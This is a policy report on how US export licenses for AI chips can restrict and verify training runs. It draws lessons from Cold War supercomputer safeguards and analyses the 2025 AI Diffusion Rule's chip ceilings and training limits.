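# Restricting and verifying what licensees may train on exported AI chips

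## What an export license for AI chips can restrict

The United States requires a government license for many exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A license covers a particular recipient and purpose, and the government can attach terms to it. Some terms, including ones that were withdrawn or only proposed, concern what the recipient may train on the chips, for whom, and what may happen to the resulting model. The United States put comparable terms on exported supercomputers in the 1980s. Such terms are harder to check than to write because the chips run in a foreign data center, often for customers the exporter has never met, and the outside of a chip doesn't show what it is computing.

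The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover shipment out of the United States (an "export"), later shipment from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") and handover within a foreign country (an "in-country transfer"). A chip can therefore stay under US rules long after it leaves the United States.

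### How BIS licenses a shipment

Under BIS's general prohibitions, the destination, the recipient or the intended use can trigger the need for a license. For advanced chips, it is usually the destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19, 2026 for countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and D:5 (US arms embargo, including China). They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the recipient there is headquartered in the US and qualifies for an exclusion. The location of the recipient's headquarters can matter as much as the destination. For example, exporters need a license to ship to a Chinese company's subsidiary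 in London, under a November 2023 requirement that BIS reaffirmed in May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026).

The exporter's application describes the chips, the parties and the use. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the regulations on processing applications, gives the agency nine days from registration to approve the application, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days from referral to recommend denial or approval, with or without conditions. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go through a series of interagency committees and can reach the President.

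The rules allow at most 90 days for all this, but the clock can stop for several reasons, including the steps most relevant to a limit on training. It stops while the applicant considers proposed conditions, and it can stop while BIS checks a recipient abroad or the State Department seeks assurances from the recipient's government about how the items will be used. After signaling a denial, BIS can also suspend the clock to negotiate changes and get the foreign parties to agree to them.

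The license covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and dollar value, and generally lasts four years. A false statement in the application voids it from the day of issue. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and can order a shipment already in transit to turn back. Revocation is less effective against chips already running in a foreign data center, where BIS has to rely mostly on penalties and its power to refuse the next license.

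### Conditions, review policies, exceptions and end-use controls

The regulations place several kinds of requirements on chip exports, and these apply at different times, though people often call them all "conditions".

A license condition is a requirement that BIS writes into a particular license. Breaking it violates the EAR, as BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) explain, and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. BIS sometimes also adds a "rider", which only clarifies or reminds. Since December 2014 BIS has generally left out conditions such as "no military end use", reasoning that a license never covers a use missing from the application. By the same logic, a license could restrict training without any condition. If an application describes a cluster for running a bank's customer-service software, training a large new model on it arguably falls outside the license.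 This argument is stronger when the exporter has described the use precisely, and BIS warns that vague applications lead to more conditions.

License conditions can also lapse. Under Part 750 of the EAR, once an item no longer needs a license for its destination, or qualifies for an exception, the exporter and the foreign recipient are no longer bound by the conditions they accepted earlier. They must still follow the general rules of the EAR, and they remain liable for past violations. This matters for AI chips because they age quickly. If BIS later decontrols an old chip, any training limits in earlier licenses for it also end.

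A review policy governs how BIS decides an application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the exporter overcomes the presumption, while case-by-case review has no such default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China and Macau of chips such as Nvidia's H200, a data-center processor, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify facts about supply, security and customers. BIS can therefore use a review policy to obtain promises much like those in a license condition, although the policy formally sets only the terms on which BIS will consider the application.

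A license exception lets exporters ship without applying for a license if they follow its published terms. Officials do not review individual deals beforehand. BIS created several exceptions for AI chips in January 2025 and removed some of them in November 2026.

An end-use control requires a license because of what someone will do with an item, even if the item and destination would not otherwise require one. *EAR Part 744*, a BIS training presentation by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, calls these "catch-all" controls. The older ones concern weapons, and the newest covers chips in data centers that rent substantial computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

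### Whom the terms bind once the chips are abroad

The exporter holds the license and is responsible for all its terms, except those directed at someone else. It must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the license requires it, get their written acknowledgment. This arrangement is awkward for a limit on training because the data center operator or its customer decides whether to comply, and the exporter may be unable to monitor either one's machines.

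Many duties under the EAR depend on what a company knows, and BIS defines "knowledge" broadly. It includes both positive knowledge of a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Regulators can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it knows or willfully avoids learning them, so declining to ask does not protect an exporter. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance tells companies to look for "red flags" in a transaction. BIS can also remove any doubt by telling an exporter directly that a particular customer or use is off limits.

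Even so, a broad definition of knowledge does little to cover decisions made after the chips are sold. A cloud company may order chips in March with no plan to train a large model, then sign a customer in October who wants to train one. The exporter could not have known this in March. A license condition that continues to bind the operator fits this case better, provided somebody can find out how the chips were used.

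Part 744 of the EAR identifies the users and uses that concern BIS most. It usually requires a license rather than imposing an outright ban, though licenses are often hard to get. According to Tongele and colleagues, "military end users" include armed services, national police, government intelligence organizations, and anyone whose work is meant to support a military end use. The countries covered include China and Russia. A separate control covers the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of ten countries' armed forces. Others cover nuclear explosives, missiles and drones, and chemical and biological weapons.

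The Entity List names organizations that the government has reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury decide who goes on it. An organization can be listed just for blocking a BIS inspection. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* would automatically extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

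Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil fine per violation in 2026 is about $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip order, the limit will be twice the transaction's value. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges. I expect fines to matter less to a foreign operator with no US staff or assets than the threat of losing access to the next generation of chips.

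### Training, inference and model weights

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. A newly designed model produces nearly meaningless output until developers train it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes training as running large quantities of data through the model while an optimization algorithm repeatedly evaluates the results and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips working together. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

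Inference means running a trained model to answer users' questions, with its internal numbers held fixed. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a popular service produces so many answers that inference can also fill a large data center. The same chips can do both jobs, so a rule that allows one and forbids the other cannot rely only on which chip models are exported.

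Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model without paying to train it again. BIS calls weights valuable intellectual property, partly because model designs are often public or can be reverse engineered, while good weights are expensive to reproduce. Because weights are data, a company can train a model in one country and copy its weights to another in an afternoon. For a time, BIS directly controlled the export of some unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

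### Four things a rule can limit

A rule about training on exported chips can limit the number of chips, the user, the activity or the resulting weights. The January 2026 policy on China contains some version of each.

Limits on the user are the most familiar, because export regulators have always asked who will receive the goods. The 2026 policy requires the exporter to confirm that no military end user or listed entity will get remote access to the chips, and to pass on the recipient's procedures for screening customers. These limits can be evaded if a permitted customer acts on behalf of a forbidden one.

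A limit on activity forbids a kind of work, whoever does it. Weapons work is the standard example, and a cap on the size of a training run would be another. Customer records are less useful for checking these limits, because an operator may know exactly who rented 5,000 chips for a month without knowing whether the customer trained one large model or served several small ones.

A license can also restrict who receives the weights of models trained on the chips. Under the 2026 policy, if the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer those weights to users not listed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. This covers a case that the other limits miss, in which a legitimate user trains a model for a legitimate purpose and then gives it to someone else. But inspecting the chips afterwards would not reveal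 the transfer, because copying the weights does not change the hardware.

The number of chips is the easiest thing to check, at least at the border, because every license already states a quantity. How much training those chips allow depends on how fast they are and how long they run. The 2026 policy caps the total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau at half that of the same product shipped to US customers. This limits the national total but not the size of any one buyer's cluster.

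### From chips to training time

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the operation's bit length, which is the number of binary digits used to store each number. The count uses "dense" operations, which exclude the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that advantage. For example, a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score at either bit length.

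The H200 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is below the January 2026 policy's limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review.

TPP also gives a rough estimate of how long a fleet of chips needs to reach a given training total:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (fleet TPP ÷ 16 × 10^12 × utilization)

Dividing the fleet's TPP by 16 gives trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 10^12 converts that to operations per second. Utilization is the share of the theoretical maximum that the fleet achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

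Take 10,000 H200s at an assumed utilization of 40%. Their combined TPP is about 158 million, which gives 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second in theory and about 4 × 10^18 in use. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 25 million seconds, or 293 days. Other fleets scale in proportion:

| H200s in the fleet | Fleet TPP | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
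| 1,000 | 15.8 million | 293 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 1.58 billion | 3 days | 29 days |

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. At 30% utilization, the 10,000-chip run takes 390 days. If the developer keeps the original utilization but trains with 8-bit numbers, the 16 in the formula becomes an 8 and the time halves to about 146 days, although the fleet's TPP stays the same. The estimate also assumes that the whole fleet works on a single run.

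A cap on chips thus limits the speed of training but not the total computation, since a small fleet can reach any total given enough time. Limiting speed may be enough to restrict frontier training. BIS wrote in January 2025 that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year. If that pace continued, an owner of 1,000 H200s who took eight years to reach 10^26 operations would finish with a model far below the frontier at that time. The cap only has this effect if it counts all the chips the owner can link together. Ten separately licensed fleets of 1,000 chips, joined by a fast enough network, could train nearly as fast as the 10,000-chip fleet in the table.

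## Safeguards on exported supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s

The United States first tried to control what foreigners ran on exported computers when supercomputers were few enough to count. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a secret memo from August of that year, counted 109 US-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding those at the Department of Defense. A supercomputer was then a single very fast machine that typically cost $10 million or more, and the same machine could forecast the weather, break codes or help design a nuclear warhead. Officials could find out where each machine was, but it was much harder to find out what people were computing on it.

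### The arrangement with Japan

In 1984, only the United States and Japan made supercomputers. That March, US officials decided to seek a common policy with Japan, which agreed to put a "no access" clause in its foreign sales. The clause barred access by nationals of the communist countries targeted by CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had coordinated export controls since 1949. It also covered Chinese nationals, and it applied wherever the machine was. Japan also enforced the policy by refusing visas, about three dozen of them by August 1985. The US government classified the existence of the arrangement.

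According to the State Department memo, officials expected monitoring to work mainly as a deterrent. They thought visiting scientists were unlikely to run weapons calculations if they believed someone was watching, but might take the risk if they needed a supercomputer for something important and the chance of detection was low. The United States had no such monitoring at home, where scientists from these countries had already used US supercomputers for hundreds of hours. Officials considered several remedies, including banning access and having each computer center screen the visitors' programs. The National Science Foundation, which funded university supercomputer centers, accepted most of the proposed physical security but called the measures for remote terminals unworkable because there were so many terminals.

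For its first seven years the arrangement had no published rules. The two governments coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they identified by name, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored. Commerce worked out the safeguards for each sale informally with the manufacturer. A new machine came under the arrangement if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops). Manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japan was easier on its own companies.

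In 1991 the governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). An H200 performs about five million times as many, though on shorter numbers. Like the TPP measure used for AI chips, Mtops accounted for the length of the numbers a machine worked on. Each government got 30 days to review the other's license applications. The White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) state that exports to countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would require "strict safeguards against misuse".

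### Weather computers for India and China

India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150. Talks were deadlocked for a year over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to make surprise inspections, and India objected that both would infringe on its sovereignty. The negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 and kept its details secret, but observers widely believed that the United States had dropped both demands.

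India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. In October 1987 it settled for the one-processor X-MP/14, for $20 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. The slower model limited what India could compute without anyone having to monitor its use. A second agreement signed the same day set guidelines for later US computer exports to India, so any upgrade would need Washington's consent. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi told President Reagan that he hoped the machine would be "upgraded quickly", in a letter held by the National Security Archive (1987). The following month a member of India's upper house asked why the government was buying a computer of "inferior quality", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987).

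The weather center, NCMRWF, dedicated its Cray in March 1989. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), an article in an Indian magazine, the United States placed it under "direct US security" until 1994. If so, India conceded more than the 1986 reports suggested.

The staff enforced the limit on use at least once. In May 1992 the Indian press reported that aeronautical engineers had brought the weather center "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and that the center had turned them away. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reported that Cray's managers cited this as proof that safeguards worked. It is fairly weak proof, because the engineers were open about what they wanted. A meteorologist running missile calculations disguised as a forecast would have been a harder test. Still, an Indian government laboratory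 did refuse to let Indian defense engineers use its computer, which people skeptical of written assurances might not have expected.

China's machine was also for weather forecasting. Five days before leaving office in January 1993, President George H. W. Bush cleared the sale of a Cray M92 over objections from the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies, according to Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton*. Opponents pointed out that the machine could also simulate nuclear reactions. At 650 million calculations per second, the M92 was far above the 1991 threshold, so a buyer in a country of concern should have faced the strict safeguards. Weather forecasting is relatively easy to monitor because a forecasting service runs much the same programs on much the same schedule every day, so an unfamiliar job should stand out.

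A research university is harder to monitor. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore also ordered a Cray, and the company built it, but US officials argued for two years about how to keep the institute from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then it had spent $10 million, about the price of the Cray, on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and the United States could not control how it was used. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that opposed such sales, thought this vindicated US policy because India had been forced to build its own. Cray's director of international trade affairs thought the US government had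 created a competitor. Neither view held up for long, because in 1996 another US company, Digital Equipment, shipped a supercomputer to the same institute, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

### The 36 safeguards

The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, gave the fullest statement of the safeguards in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The rule listed 36 possible license conditions in Part 776 of the EAR, which the bureau later moved to Supplement No. 3 to Part 742. The bureau chose which conditions to apply to each license. The buyer had to sign a safeguard plan, and the buyer's government had to certify it and promise to tell the United States of any evidence that circumstances had changed.

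Several conditions look like compromises on sovereignty of the kind India had wanted. The buyer supplied the security staff, but the exporter's representatives guided them and had to be present for certain tasks, such as opening accounts and assigning passwords. Only the exporter's representatives could see or change the operating system's source code. A steering committee of the importing country's nationals oversaw the computer, while a technical committee that included at least one of the exporter's employees approved every account. At a university, another group of experts from each department had to review all requests to use the machine.

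The most elaborate condition divided all work into two modes. In development mode, users could write and test programs with limited computing resources, once someone had verified that the application fit the approved purpose. In production mode, they had the full power of the machine but could not alter a program. Before a program could move from one mode to the other, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it matched the approved use. The operating system recorded how each production job behaved and built a statistical profile. If a certified weather program started behaving like something else, the change would in principle show up in these records. The staff could also stop a run in progress and inspect its output.

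The other conditions covered access, records and hardware, and the table groups the main ones. The entries in the last column are inferences from the rules, not recorded evasions.

| Safeguard | What it could catch or prevent | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secure building, named users and a stated purpose | A relocated machine or an unapproved user | An approved user doing forbidden work |
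| No access for nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria | Direct use by those nationals | Secret work by an approved user on their behalf |
| Usage logs and a monthly limit on processor time | Unknown accounts and unexplained heavy use | Forbidden work within a normal allowance |
| Inspection of programs, data and output | Code unrelated to the approved purpose | Code that serves both permitted and forbidden purposes |
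| Exporter's staff on site | Altered logs and unauthorized accounts | Specialized work they could not interpret |
| Limits on networks and remote terminals | Unapproved use from outside the building | Results that a user carried out by hand |
| Exporter's control of repairs and spare parts | Unapproved upgrades | Misuse of the machine as delivered |
| Quarterly audits and yearly inspections | Mismatches between logs, files and approved uses | Files that a user deleted before anyone sampled them |

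The safeguards depended on one another. The exporter kept control of the operating system because a log is useful only if the user can't edit it. The limit on processor time gave inspectors a reason to ask questions, but they needed the stored programs to answer those questions. The buyer paid the consultant who served as auditor, but both governments had to approve the consultant, which was supposed to make the auditor independent.

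The bureau usually asked for fewer safeguards if the computer was dedicated to commercial work such as banking, insurance or reservations. These customers could let the barred nationals use the machine, provided they did not let them program it. Without programming access, a person using a reservation system could not make it calculate a missile's trajectory.

A more basic weakness of inspections was that an inspector could read every line of a scientific user's program and still not know what the results were for. Milhollin made this point in The Washington Post (1990), when the government was considering sales to Brazil, Israel and India. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer would be free to compute the flow of air around wings and fuselages, using computations "basically the same as those used for missiles". Hebrew University in Jerusalem could study nuclear fusion with the same computations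 that a hydrogen bomb designer needs. Milhollin also argued that inspections would cost more than some sales were worth. He expected a few years of visits to Embraer to cost more than the profit on its $400,000 purchase.

Deterrence partly answers this objection, since a user who can disguise a calculation may still fear that a colleague or auditor will recognize it. That fear is weaker if the user's own government wants the calculation done, which was the worry about these countries.

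### Did the safeguards work?

There is little direct evidence of whether the safeguards worked. Goodman and colleagues judged that controls on high-performance computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few examples of countries of concern covertly acquiring and using Western machines during the Cold War. But they were judging the whole policy, which kept most such machines out of those countries, so their conclusion is little help in determining whether logs and inspectors would have caught misuse of a lawfully sold machine. The engineers turned away in India are the clearest case of a safeguard changing what someone did.

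The well-known diversions of the 1990s do not show whether safeguard plans worked, because no plan covered the computers involved. The January 1996 rule let exporters sell machines of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian users in India, China, Russia and similar countries without applying for a license. They did need a license to sell machines above 2,000 Mtops to nuclear or military users there, so they had to find out which kind of customer they had.

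In January 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced at a press conference that the ministry had acquired US-made supercomputers. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, put the total at five, four of them Silicon Graphics servers small enough to stand beside a desk. Silicon Graphics had sent machines through a distributor in Moscow to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main laboratories for designing nuclear warheads, without applying for a license. A vice president explained that the company did not know Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. But the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* pointed out that a guide the Commerce Department published for exporters in 1995 gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons".

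IBM and Convex did apply for licenses to sell to Chelyabinsk-70 and its sister laboratory, Arzamas-16, but the government returned the applications without action, according to an account of a congressional hearing published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Russian ministry first said it wanted supercomputers for environmental modeling, but Mikhailov later admitted in a letter to the US energy secretary that one would help "confirm the reliability" of the nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. At the hearing, Milhollin said the Silicon Graphics processors had four to ten times the computing power of anything the Russians had before.

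In 1997 exporters sent several high-performance computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China without a license, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress now called the Government Accountability Office. One laboratory publicized its purchase, which appears to have surprised the US government. A laboratory that kept quiet might have gone unnoticed for longer. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before exporting such computers to countries of concern, and by requiring checks on the machines after shipment.

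The government eventually handed the screening to sellers. The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. Because the safeguards were license conditions, they no longer applied to sales without a license. Officials at first opposed a sale to a secret military site in Israel because US personnel could not enter it, which made a safeguard plan impossible. Someone at Cray described the recipient as "known but not trusted," according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. After the threshold rose to 7,000 Mtops, the machine no longer needed a plan, and the government allowed the sale even though the site was still closed to US personnel.

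### Rising thresholds and clusters

Governments raised the threshold repeatedly because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In 1991 the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) included the view that fixed thresholds for supercomputers were already obsolete. The main changes were:

| Date | Level | What it governed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | 100 Mflops | New machines covered by the US-Japan arrangement |
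| 1991 | 195 Mtops | Definition of a supercomputer, with safeguards |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops | Licenses for civilian users in India, China, Russia and similar countries |
| March 2002 | 85,000 Mtops | Post-shipment reports on exports to such countries |

Goodman and colleagues estimated lower and upper bounds for a sensible performance threshold. The lower bound was the performance below which controls could no longer work because machines were too numerous, too small and sold through too many channels to track. The upper bound came from the least demanding military applications that still needed a machine above the lower bound. If the lower bound rose above the performance that the important applications needed, controls on computers would no longer prevent them.

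For mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They found a group of weapons research applications starting at about 7,000 and a group of military operations, including surveillance and missile defense, starting at about 10,000. This left some room for a threshold. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, above the start of the first group, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, well above the start of the second.

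GAO thought the government had relied too heavily on this study. It found that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) added that the executive branch had relaxed the controls without making that assessment itself. The criticism of the process seems fair. The Silicon Graphics sale partly supports both sides. The small servers, sold through a distributor, fit the study's description of hard-to-control machines, but the seller could have identified the customer from a government guide.

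Clusters made the problem worse because the thresholds applied to the performance of a single computer, and a buyer could link many smaller ones, as India had done with the Param. The Bureau of Export Administration cited the spread of multiprocessor workstations, fast communications links and software for running hard problems across networks as reasons for easing the rules in 1996. Goodman and colleagues warned that networked systems were hard to control and could not be properly rated with a single performance number, but they gave clusters little weight in their estimates, so their lower bound may have been too low. In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott published a second study with Patrick Homer, which found, in the words of the Commerce Department's announcement, that the technology was "evolving at an astounding rate".

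In April 2006 the government adopted a new measure of computer performance and removed the EAR's section on high-performance computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The EAR's instructions for license applications still mention security safeguard plans for such computers.

### What carries over to AI chips

Several of the old conditions would apply to an AI data center with little change. A license can still name the site, the operator and the purpose. The monthly limit on processor time could become a limit on chip-hours per customer, which cloud companies already record for billing. The user should still not control the log, though someone other than a Cray engineer would have to protect it.

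A limit on the size of a training run would avoid part of the problem Milhollin described. Aircraft and missile calculations can be identical, so the inspector has to judge the user's intentions. With a size limit, the inspector could calculate whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations without knowing what the model is for. The inspector would still have to establish which jobs belonged to the same run, and a rule against training models for military use would again require judging intentions.

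Clusters may also be less of a loophole than they were in the 1990s. The AI chip rules apply to the chips themselves, so every controlled chip in a large cluster must be licensed or otherwise authorized. Buyers can still link chips that fall below the threshold, and if these become fast enough, regulators will face the same pressure to raise the threshold.

Exporters have less control over the hardware now. Cray did all the maintenance, controlled the spare parts, and could lose permission to supply more if the buyer broke the rules. A failed part might stop a supercomputer from working altogether, whereas the owner of 10,000 AI chips can lose a few every week and keep using the rest.

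The largest difference from modern clusters is the number of machines and users. The safeguards were designed for one computer in one building, with a small group of people who could learn what each program did. A modern cluster may have tens of thousands of chips running jobs that start and stop all day. If inspectors read every customer's source code and data, as they could then, they would also expose the trade secrets of companies that never signed a safeguard plan.

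The old rules generally banned terminals outside the computer facility. A cloud company could not operate under that ban, because most of its customers are remote. According to the 1985 State Department memo, the operators of two of the thirty supercomputers in private hands in the United States already rented time to any customer. Officials expected these machines to be especially hard to monitor, because the operator of a rental service knows less about its customers than a university knows about its users.

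## Limits on frontier training in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

Few operators rented out supercomputers in 1985, but by 2025 companies routinely rented AI chips by the hour, so a limit on frontier training had to cover renters as well as owners. BIS tried to write such a limit in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on January 15, 2025. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text is still worth reading closely because BIS had to decide how many chips to allow and what data center owners should promise.

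### The government's case

Earlier chip controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and other countries of concern. In the new rule, BIS turned to large numbers of chips going anywhere else. It reasoned that developers need very large clusters to train the most advanced models, so the government could influence where those models are made by controlling where the clusters are located. BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no license requirement. It also argued that a more capable model could help a non-expert make chemical or biological weapons, and that a thief could instantly send copies of its weights around the world.

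BIS also wanted time for the government to study the risks of each generation of frontier models, and for developers to work on safeguards, before the next group of countries got the means to train them. Most countries would have given up the ability to train frontier models themselves, but people there could still have used the best ones over the internet, which the rule did not restrict.

The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, then eased that requirement for some. The most trusted group was the United States and 18 allies and partners. Ten of them were EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS kept its strict controls on the D:5 countries and Macau. All other countries, including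 India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, fell between these two groups, and most of the new limits applied to them.

### The chip owner's promise

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let exporters ship any number of chips to a company located and headquartered in the trusted group, once the owner of the chips had signed a certification. The owner promised not to put the chips to a use, or pass them to a user, that Part 744 of the EAR prohibits, and not to transfer them to a company from outside the group. The owner also promised that nobody would use the chips to rent out computing to such a company for training a controlled model, roughly one with unpublished weights trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS could authorize exceptions to any of these promises.

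Under these terms, a German cloud company could train a model of any size for itself or for a French developer. It could not rent chips to a Polish developer for a 10^26-operation training run, although all three companies operate in the European Union's single market. Only 10 of the 27 EU members were in the trusted group, and Poland was not one of them. The German company could still rent the Polish developer chips for inference or for training a smaller model.

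Each owner signed the certification once, however many shipments followed. The exporter had to send it to BIS only if the owner was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip with the same TPP as the H200). At 40% utilization, an owner of 15,000 H100s could have hosted a complete 10^26-operation run in about 195 days without BIS ever seeing its certification. The exception did not require usage logs or regular reports from the owner. The certification would have helped BIS punish a breach, but BIS would have had to learn of the breach some other way.

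### Ceilings on the number of chips

Outside the trusted group, BIS relied mainly on limiting how many chips a buyer or country could have. It offered several routes.

Small buyers could use License Exception Low Processing Performance, which let a company buy up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license and without making any promise about training. BIS counted purchases from all exporters together and attributed them to the buyer's ultimate parent. Exporters had to ship directly rather than through a distributor, and had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

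Larger buyers could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would presume approval until the country's installed chips reached 790 million TPP, then deny further applications. This was a single allocation for 2025 through 2027. Chips that broke or left the country stopped counting toward it. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%.

A data center company could also seek approval as a "validated end user", which let it receive chips without a license for each shipment. A "national" validated end user had a separate ceiling for each country where it was approved, and chips it received under that ceiling did not count against the country's allocation. The ceiling rose every quarter until the start of 2027. BIS set the ceiling at the cluster size it expected to be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models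 would need.

The table shows these ceilings in H100s and the estimated time each fleet would take to reach 10^26 operations, again at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Route | Ceiling in TPP | Approximate H100s | Time to 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-volume exception, one year's purchases | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
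| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| The same, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 11 days |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

The country allocation gives 790 million ÷ 16 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 5.06 million seconds, or 59 days. The ceilings are all close to round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose them as chip counts and then converted them to TPP.

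The low-volume exception looks safe by this measure. A buyer who bought the full amount every January would own 5,100 H100s in the third year and pass 10^26 operations after about two years and seven months. Leading developers would have moved well beyond that scale by then.

BIS wrote that its licensing policy for the country allocation would let users "develop any AI models short of the frontier", but a single company that obtained a country's whole allocation and linked the chips together could have trained a controlled model in two months. The review policy for these licenses contained no limit on training, though BIS could have added one as a condition of individual licenses. Several buyers would probably have shared the allocation, so training would have taken longer.

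The rule's training promises and chip ceilings were mismatched because BIS defined the frontier in two ways. The promises used a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, while the ceilings for validated end users rose with the expected growth of the largest clusters. A fleet a full generation behind the leaders could still exceed the threshold in days. By 2027, a national validated end user could have had 320,000 H100s in one country, and the ceiling would have done almost nothing to keep its training runs below 10^26 operations.

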